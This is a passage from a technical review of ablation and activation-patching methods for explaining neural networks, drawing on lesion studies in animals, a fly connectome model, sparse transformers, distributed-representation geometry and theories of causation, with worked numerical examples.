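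The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* describes a 2015 study that compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions of the same brain area in rats and songbirds. Silencing severely disrupted learned skills that survived the lesions. In the rats, the area was the part of motor cortex that controls the forelimbs. Used alone, the two methods would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the skill depends on motor cortex. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that an acute manipulation can "produce effects at a distance".

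In the songbirds, the damage seems to have come from such a distant effect. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, silencing one forebrain area caused the deficit by disturbing the activity of a second area downstream, and the behaviour recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity. The silenced area may therefore have provided background input that the downstream area needed to work normally, without specifying the behaviour. Removing the position code in X-Proportion has a comparable effect, since the code is the same for every input but the head can't work without it.

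Ablating a component of a transformer is more like silencing than a lesion. The weights stay fixed, so later layers have no time to adapt to the loss. Self-repair happens within a single run and uses responses the model has already learned, whereas the birds recovered through a slower adjustment. The closest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to ablate a component, train the model a little further and test it again. A substitute that takes less compute is to check whether mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation.

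Comparing silencing with lesions does not always show whether a brain area is directly involved in a behavior. As *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out, an animal may recover because the lesioned area was never directly involved, or because another area took over its function. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that such experiments are hard to interpret whenever a function is distributed over a large network.

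### Enumerating every circuit

If a network is small enough, a researcher can test every possible circuit, so none is missed. Even in networks of this size, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that explanations are not unique.

Suppose three hidden units each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. Any two units reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and neither can be left out. The network therefore has three circuits that are both faithful and minimal. With 20 such units and a threshold of 10, it would have 184,756 such circuits.

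More data or a better search cannot identify the right circuit among these, because each leaves out units that the network uses in exactly the same way. The correct explanation is that any ten of these twenty units suffice, which no single subset can express. The differing circuits that repeated searches found in Pythia models may partly reflect the same problem. In the twenty-unit example, the completeness test would reject all 184,756 circuits, because removing one unit breaks the circuit but not the full network.

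### A model with a fly's wiring

Testing every component individually is feasible in much larger networks. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) did this with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues released in 2024. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and its wiring follows the connectome, a map of the connections between cells in a real fly. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the connection strengths, along with a decoder that estimates motion from the activity of 34 units, each of which is a cell type or part of one. They released 50 versions with the same wiring but different trained strengths.

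All the synapses from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength, and Dhawan counts each such group as one connection, which gives 604 connections. In ten of the models, Dhawan ablated each connection individually and measured how the decoded motion changed, so the true effect of each single ablation is known, although the overall mechanism is not.

These measurements confirm, in a trained network, what the compiled models showed. Dhawan compared the measured effects with EAP's gradient-based estimates. When the effects were measured by mean ablation, EAP scores designed for zero ablation had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with them, compared with 0.87 for scores designed for mean ablation. Both sets of scores separated the 20 most important connections from the rest well, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97. A mismatch between the estimate and the ablation therefore distorts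 most of the ranking but has less effect on which connections rank near the top.

#### From single effects to a circuit

Dhawan then tested whether the most important connections could together reproduce the behaviour on eight clips of moving stripes. A circuit passed if, on at least six of the clips, its decoded direction was within 45° of the full model's, its motion signal was between half and twice as strong as the full model's, and its overall activity stayed within bounds.

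When Dhawan set all other connections to zero, circuits made of the top-ranked connections needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to pass. This was true even when Dhawan ranked the connections by their measured effects, so errors in the estimates can't explain it. The reported sizes are all 80, 160, 320 or 604, which suggests that Dhawan tried only a few sizes, and the real thresholds could be lower. A greedy search, which repeatedly added whichever connection helped most, found no passing circuit of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten models.

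The circuits looked very small when each ablated connection carried its own average current over the clip instead of zero. Under this replacement, the greedy search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. The fair comparison is with the greedy search under zero ablation, which never succeeded, not with the 320 top-ranked connections.

Only three of those 16 circuits contained a path from a photoreceptor, a cell that detects light, to an input of the decoder. The other 13 gave the right direction on most clips even though no visual input could reach the decoder through them.

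The information came from the replacement values. Dhawan had calculated each average from the intact model's response to the same clip used to test the circuit. Suppose a connection carries an average current of 5 when the stripes move right and 1 when they move left. Its replacement value is then 5 for the rightward clip and 1 for the leftward clip. The ablation removes the moment-to-moment variation but preserves the direction, so the decoder still receives the answer from the supposedly ablated connections.

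Dhawan avoids this leak by calculating the averages from other clips, in which the stripes move in directions that are not part of the measurement. The change made only a moderate difference to single ablations. For one of the two behaviours measured, the two kinds of average agreed on about 16 of the 20 most important connections. A leak through one connection matters little while the other 603 work normally, but when an experimenter ablates nearly all 604 at once, the leaks together can supply the whole answer. Dhawan reports the circuit search only for zeros and same-clip averages, so it is unclear how large the circuits would be with averages from other clips.

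Wang and colleagues' test of the indirect object circuit does not have this flaw, because its means came from sentences with different names. But a similar leak could occur in any experiment that averages a component's output over positions in the prompt being tested.

A lenient score can also make tiny circuits appear to work. In another test, Dhawan counted a circuit as successful if it produced at least 80% of the full model's output on one stimulus, with no upper limit. The search found circuits of two to eight connections. Their outputs varied widely, sometimes exceeding a thousand times the normal value, and none reproduced the full model's output on more than two of the eight clips.

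#### The textbook pathway

Decades of research on flies have identified the cell types that detect motion, so ablation results can also be checked against these known pathways. In each model, Dhawan silenced every cell type outside the pathways and measured the T4 and T5 cells, whose responses in real flies depend on the direction of motion. A model passed if at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept roughly the same preferred direction and at least half of their selectivity for it.

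Only 4 of the 50 models passed with the textbook pathways alone. The pathways are still relevant, since random sets of cell types of the same size almost always scored zero. A greedy search that could add other cell types found a passing set in 25 models. These sets shared a few cell types but otherwise differed, even though all the models have the same wiring.

The failures are hard to attribute to one cause. Silencing sets a cell type's output to zero. As in the songbirds, this can remove background input that other cells need, in this case T4 and T5. The trained models may also have solved the task differently from a real fly, since the wiring diagram shows only which connections are possible, and the trained strengths determine which of them a model relies on. In the intact models, only 190 of 400 preferred directions were within 45° of the directions biologists have measured.

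### Models trained to have readable circuits

Researchers can also train models so that their circuits are easier to find and check. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

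Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, down to individual neurons and attention channels. They mean-ablated everything else, using averages over the whole training distribution. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

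Part of this difference may come from how they measure size. Their search removes neurons and channels, and they then measure size mainly by counting the non-zero weights between those that remain. If ten neurons feed ten others, a dense model has 100 such weights, while a sparse one may have only a few.

The researchers also did the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, and performance on the task fell sharply. No other part of the model could make up for the loss, unlike when the name movers are ablated in GPT-2 small. However, both tests measured only performance on the task, so they do not show whether removing a circuit leaves the model's other abilities intact.

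The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. An ablation could affect something else through the other 32.

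#### Predictions beyond ablation

Because the circuits are readable, Gao and colleagues could test an explanation by predicting new behaviour. To determine how many brackets should close a list, a circuit in one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both errors occurred in the full model, without any ablation. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

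A successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find the circuit. It also avoids having to choose what replaces the missing parts. Jonas and Kording's lesions would not support a comparable prediction, since a list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs is of little use for predicting how another game would fail.

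The choice of ablation still affected which circuits the team found. In early experiments, they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt. One task asks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the variable has the same name in both prompts of a pair. Swapping activations therefore left the name intact, and the search missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Resample ablation misses the position code in X-Proportion for the same reason. Averaging activations over all the training text does not preserve the name, so the circuits found with mean ablation included the copying part.

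#### Limits of sparse models

Sparse training reduces redundancy but does not eliminate it. In the bracket-counting circuit, one attention layer largely repeats a signal from the previous layer. The researchers removed the copy and scaled up the original to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide cases in which several components share a signal for other reasons. After every search, they adjusted the scale and offset of the circuit's output, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general.

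Some neurons in the circuits respond to more than one concept, especially in the harder tasks. The circuits also do not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing. The team found it much harder to get good results when it replaced the supposedly irrelevant activations with randomly drawn ones instead of averages. The models may therefore depend on some components that seemed irrelevant under mean ablation, or the random values may have disrupted the circuits.

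The largest obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark. This result, which they describe as preliminary, shows that the two models have related signals, but not yet that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute its answer.

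## Why ablation misleads when representations are distributed

The result of ablating a neuron is easy to interpret if the neuron has only one function. But ordinary language models use distributed representations, which store information in patterns of activity across neurons. One neuron is often part of many patterns, so ablating it damages several features slightly and may not remove any of them.

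### Two features on four neurons

Take four neurons and two features, each a direction of length one in the space of their activations:

*v* = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and *w* = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

A feature's strength, called its reading here, is the dot product of the neurons' state with the feature's direction. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) has a reading of 2 on *v* and 0 on *w*, so it contains the first feature but not the second. The table shows what happens to this state and to (2, 0, 2, 0), which contains both features at strength 2.

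| Starting state | Ablation | Resulting state | Reading on *v* | Reading on *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | zero neuron 1 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | project out *v* | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | none | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | zero neuron 1 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | zero neuron 2 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
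| (2, 0, 2, 0) | project out *v* | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing neuron 1 in the first state removes only a quarter of *v* and creates a negative amount of *w*, where there was none. A later component that takes *w* as input will then receive a signal that did not come from the model's input. In the second state, zeroing neuron 2 does nothing, even though the neuron belongs to both patterns, because the two features cancel at that neuron and leave it at zero.

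Zeroing neuron *i* in a state *h* changes the reading on a direction *d* by −*h*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, so zeroing an active neuron disturbs every feature in which it has a nonzero weight. Mean ablation has the same problem, with *h*ᵢ replaced by its distance from the mean. If a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, zeroing one removes only 0.1% of it. A sweep that ablates one neuron at a time could therefore find no important neuron for a feature that is essential to the model.

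Projecting out a direction avoids this. The experimenter subtracts from the state its component along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

This removes *v* completely and leaves *w* as it was, because the two directions are at right angles.

### More features than neurons

With four neurons, there can be at most four directions at right angles, so any fifth feature must overlap at least one of the others. For example, *u* = (1, 0, 0, 0) has a dot product of ½ with *v*.

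Suppose the state contains only *u*, at strength 1. The reading on *v* is still 0.5, although *v* is absent. Projecting out *v* turns the state into (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and lowers the reading on *u* from 1 to 0.75. The experimenter meant to delete *v* but removed a quarter of *u*, a share equal to the square of the overlap between them.

Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, makes overlaps between features unavoidable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in toy models in 2022. Superposition works if few features are active at once, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

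In a wide network, most overlaps between feature directions can be small. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.04, so projecting out one would remove about 0.1% of the other. But related features may overlap much more than random ones, and small changes to thousands of features could add up in a later component. Projecting out a direction is more precise than zeroing a neuron, but it doesn't guarantee a local effect.

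### Directions the model does not use

To project out a feature, an experimenter must first find its direction. One method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed even if the intact model does not use the direction.

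Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the signal. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so it is causally disconnected. *h*₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value on every input.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two unused units. With *x* = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction from a run with *x* = 5 adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same output the network gives when *x* = 5. This happens because the disconnected unit's activation differs between the two runs, and patching along the direction carries part of that difference into the dormant unit, which affects the output.

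Ablating the direction is just as misleading. Projecting it out turns (1, 0, 1) into (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The output falls to 0 for any other *x* too, so the direction appears to carry the whole signal. But setting both *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero leaves the output unchanged.

#### The name task

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find a direction among its 3,072 hidden units that carried the order of the two names. The block's down projection maps these units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space cannot affect anything downstream.

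They split the learned direction into a part in this disconnected space and a remainder, and patched along each. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8. Every part of the stream can affect something later, so they counted a part as disconnected if it doesn't affect the queries of the three name movers. The table shows the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

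| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right name, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The effect of the direction in the residual stream did not depend on a disconnected part in this way.

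The results come from test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so the MLP direction does not merely fit the training examples. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random matrices, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect does not require anything the block learned.

They expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The hidden units of such a block vary with the signal passing through the residual stream, and the block can write to the direction that the later component reads. A search can therefore find a direction that combines this variation with an effect on the later component.

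The same reasoning may explain some results on editing facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits work about as well in layers that do not seem to store the fact as in layers that do. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues matched the edits of ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix, with interventions that subtract a scaled copy of the activation's component along a direction. The edits and subtractions were very similar in layers 20 to 35. The subtractions had almost no effect without their disconnected parts, so a successful edit does not show that the layer held the fact.

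#### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion, but they acknowledge that the MLP block could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the patch could disturb one of them. They consider this unlikely because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in a great many layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Several of them developed DAS to find distributed representations, which patching single neurons would miss. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too. In their view, the disconnected part reflects the network's geometry and doesn't indicate an error.

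They support this with the three-unit network. When they split the direction *h*₃ in the same way, most of it was disconnected. Patching with the remainder moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is real.

The 1.8 figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives the full 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two in this network, whichever version is used. A real MLP block has hundreds of output dimensions, so the objection is weaker against the GPT-2 result.

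Wu and colleagues also doubt that result because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they consider a failure to find any structure. The logit difference can make a trivial change look large, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the answer. But the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so the patch probably removed more than one logit on a typical prompt. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

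The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may just insert the other fact's answer, and Wu and colleagues would not expect it to work on new facts.

The two groups agree on the main measurements. In both groups' experiments, patching one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer on 70 to 75% of prompts, compared with about 4% for the MLP block. The groups differ on whether the weaker effect reveals hidden structure or creates it. For someone using ablation, it matters most that the intact model did not need the MLP direction to choose the name. Ablating both the whole block and the direction would expose the disagreement.

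Wu and colleagues also tested how widely the attention heads share the information about name order. They patched along a learned direction in the output of each head in layer 8, and no single head changed the answer. Patching the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it on fewer than 20% of prompts, while patching the layer's whole attention output changed it on about 48%. This suggests that the signal is spread over many heads. But the scores don't show that each head is useless alone, because they count only changed answers, and a head that supplies a fifth of the signal can score zero.

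### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different results even when the experimenter has the right directions. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows this with an idealised network whose output on an input *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) + Σ βᵢαᵢ(*x*)

Each term in the sum comes from one carrier, a fixed direction that a component adds to the residual stream. The carrier's strength on the input is αᵢ, and its effect on the output per unit of strength is βᵢ. Everything else contributes *c*. The network follows rule A when the output is positive and rule B when it is negative.

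Suppose there are three carriers, every β is 1, and *c* is 0.5. On an input that calls for rule A, each carrier has strength 1, so the output is 3.5. On an input that calls for rule B, each carrier has strength −0.5, so the output is −1.

Patching one carrier from the A input into the B input raises the output from −1 to 0.5, so the network switches rules. Ablating the same carrier on the B input raises the output only to −0.5, so the network keeps following rule B. Each carrier therefore looks sufficient under patching but dispensable under ablation. The remaining carriers contribute exactly what they did before the ablation, so nothing has compensated for the missing one.

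Patching changes the output by βᵢ times the difference in the carrier's strength between the inputs, while ablation changes it by the carrier's contribution on one input. These quantities need not be related, so knowing one doesn't limit what the other could be.

Khemais presents this as a difference between altering one run and altering the weights behind every run, but the inserted value seems to matter more. Khemais proves that for a single component, projecting a direction out of its activation has the same effect as projecting it out of the weights. In five trained networks, the two interventions gave outputs that agreed to within 0.00001 logits. Patching differs because it inserts evidence for the opposite rule, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

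#### Conditional collapse

Ablating all three carriers makes the output 0.5 on both inputs, so the network now follows rule A everywhere. Khemais calls this a conditional collapse, and it resembles Gemma-2's fallback to ordinary addition.

The theory gives the outputs on the two inputs after any ablation:

*s*′(A) = *s̄* − *q̄* + Ψ/2 and *s*′(B) = *s̄* − *q̄* − Ψ/2

Here *s̄* is the average of the two original outputs, *q̄* is the average contribution removed, and Ψ is the difference between the inputs that the remaining parts carry. In the example these are 1.25, 0.75 and 0, so both outputs after ablation are 0.5. If *q̄* and Ψ are both zero, each output equals *s̄*, whichever carriers the experimenter removed. The network then gets exactly one input of the pair wrong, and the sign of *s̄* determines which.

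Khemais tested these predictions on five small transformers with four layers of four heads each. Each prompt listed three keys with their values, followed by one of two markers and a token. The marker indicated whether the token was the key to look up or a code for that key. The network had to give the key's value in both cases, but had to decode the token only if it was a code.

Patching and ablation disagreed, as the theory predicts, in a network trained on the same task. Patching the first MLP block changed the answer on 85% of prompt pairs, while ablating the corresponding weights left 57% of answers correct.

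In another network, a larger ablation reversed the effect of a smaller one. Removing one head's contribution made the network decode 93% of the plain tokens, while it still got 96% of the coded prompts right. When Khemais also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the network instead read 98% of the codes literally and answered nearly all of the plain prompts correctly. An experimenter who ran only one of these ablations would wrongly predict the effect of the other.

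The idealised network cannot reverse in this way if both ablations satisfy *q̄* = 0 and Ψ = 0. In the larger ablation, *q̄* had a magnitude of 6.3, compared with 4.2 for *s̄*, so the first condition clearly failed. A real MLP block also recalculates its output when an earlier head changes, whereas the theory treats the head and the block as independent.

#### The threshold that failed

Khemais measured how much this recalculation matters by comparing the idealised prediction with each edited network's output. The interaction magnitude is the largest gap between the two, in logits. Khemais also measured how often the predicted answer matched the actual one.

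In the first 14 ablations, no interaction magnitude fell between 6.78 and 9.95. The theory predicted the network's behaviour accurately below this range and poorly above it, which suggested a threshold. Khemais then applied this rule, unchanged, to all 39 possible sets of carriers in the five networks. Nine sets broke the rule, including six of the 25 new ones, and seven fell inside the previously empty range. Some predictions succeeded with an interaction of 10.41, while others failed at 4.49.

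Khemais withdrew the threshold and kept the weaker claim that larger interactions go with less accurate predictions. The rank correlation was −0.83 across the 39 sets, and −0.90 across 15 sets in one network trained on a different task. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the interaction magnitude is the error in the predicted output, so larger interactions naturally produce more wrong answers.

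Even when relaxed to allow small deviations, the conditions for a collapse also held for only 10% of the tested combinations of prompt pair and ablation, although the collapse occurred in 44.5% of them. The theory explains what can happen in a redundant code, but experimenters cannot yet use it to predict whether a given ablation will lead to a collapse.

### When either cause would be enough

Suppose a later component fires whenever its reading on *v* is at least 1. The four-neuron state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a reading of 2. Zeroing any one neuron lowers the reading to 1.5, and zeroing any two lowers it to 1, so the component still fires. All four neurons contribute to the reading, but no single neuron is necessary for the component to fire. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A distributed representation with a threshold produces it even though no neuron duplicates another's role.

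Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973 and which underlies most ablation experiments. Under this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. But if two children throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would break it, the breaking does not depend on either throw alone. Single ablations miss causes in OR cases like this one for the same reason.

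In preemption, by contrast, one child's rock arrives first and the other child's never hits. Mueller places backup heads in this category because the name movers normally stop them from contributing. Preemption is easier to discover because an experimenter can remove the known component and look for new ones. With simultaneous causes, there may be no known component to start from.

#### Halpern's definition

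Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that covers more than simple dependence. A set of events is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The events and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables frozen at their actual values if necessary.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

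Freezing part of what happened helps identify the cause in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's can hit it. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, then without Suzy's throw the bottle stays whole, so her throw is the cause. Experimenters do something similar when they ablate the name mover heads while freezing the backup heads at their normal outputs. To measure a direct effect, they freeze every other component in the same way.

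Freezing does not help with simultaneous causes. If lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would start the fire, freezing one at its actual value and removing the other still leaves a fire. As *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) points out, Halpern's definition then counts only the two events together as the cause.

An earlier version by Halpern and Judea Pearl instead counts each event as a cause in its own right, because the fire would depend on the lightning if the arsonist had not dropped the match, according to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). Wang and colleagues' minimality test follows similar reasoning, since it removes other components before checking whether a given component makes a difference.

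Halpern's later definition identifies sets of three when applied to the four neurons. Setting any three to zero lowers the reading to 0.5 and stops the later component from firing, but it still fires if only two are set to zero. There are four such sets of three, and every neuron belongs to three of them. Under this definition, each neuron is therefore part of a cause, even though single ablations suggest that it has no responsibility. The definition does not make these sets easier to find in a large network.

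It is uncertain how often language models contain simultaneous causes. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated them in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Qin and colleagues later found a near example in a Llama model, where masking any three of four critical neurons did little harm.

Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller recommends adding signals as well as removing them. Mueller also suggests searching over sets of components and using more varied inputs. A neuron that responds to geography and one that responds to politics may both promote country names on one narrow set of questions but have different effects on another set.

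#### Effects that stop halfway

An ablation can also change an important component without changing the output, because dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

A search that keeps only components that affect the output may omit those that explain how an intermediate signal arises. Mueller examined a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists. In a previous circuit, this feature had no inputs. When Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the model's answer, the search found earlier features that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. It also found features for citation brackets, which may reflect the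 texts used more than how the model counts. Including effects on intermediate features gives a fuller explanation but also adds more irrelevant detail.

### Neurons or learned features

If features are spread over many neurons, neuron circuits should be large. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find directions that they hope correspond to single concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that these autoencoders are necessary.

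They compared circuits of neurons and learned features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they selected a circuit using 300 example pairs and tested it on 40 others. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated the components outside the circuit and scaled the logit difference as Hanna and colleagues did, except that 0 was the model with every component under study ablated. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit instead and scored the remaining model on the same scale. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

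The circuits came close to both values with about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model's MLP blocks. They were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features from MLP outputs.

One of the two changes that account for the difference from earlier comparisons is the choice of which units to treat as neurons. Earlier researchers used the outputs of MLP blocks, while Arora and colleagues used the hidden units before the down projection. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The block applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with single units during training, whereas the outputs have no preferred axes.

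They also ranked neurons with RelP, a gradient method that treats normalisation, attention weights and other non-linear steps as fixed while tracing a signal backwards. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the older method in their tests. They used RelP only to select the neurons and ran the final ablations on the original model.

Verb agreement is a simple task, and the sentences follow templates. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and altering their activations changed the answer. These results are evidence that neuron circuits can be small even when coding is distributed, at least on tasks like these.

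#### What learned features leave out

An autoencoder only approximates the activation it describes. The part it fails to reproduce, called the reconstruction error, has no interpretation. For example, if the activation is 2*v* + 0.5*w* and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 1.8*v*, the error is 0.2*v* + 0.5*w*.

An experimenter who ablates the feature for *v* must either drop this error or keep it. Dropping it also removes *w*, which was not the target. Keeping it leaves a tenth of *v* in place, which could be enough for a later component to use. Such leftovers may be one reason Farrell and colleagues could not remove knowledge by setting features to zero.

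In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the error left over from the learned features could join the circuit as a component if it ranked high enough. A feature circuit can therefore be faithful partly because of an error term that nobody can interpret. A neuron circuit has no such error because the hidden units describe the MLP block's state exactly. Learned features can also split one concept into several, or fail to respond to some cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

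However, a small neuron circuit can share its neurons with other behaviours, and Arora and colleagues' faithfulness and completeness scores do not measure this overlap. In the four-neuron state (2, 0, 2, 0), neurons 1 and 3 form a perfect circuit for *v*. Zeroing neurons 2 and 4 changes nothing, while zeroing neurons 1 and 3 removes *v* entirely, along with *w*.
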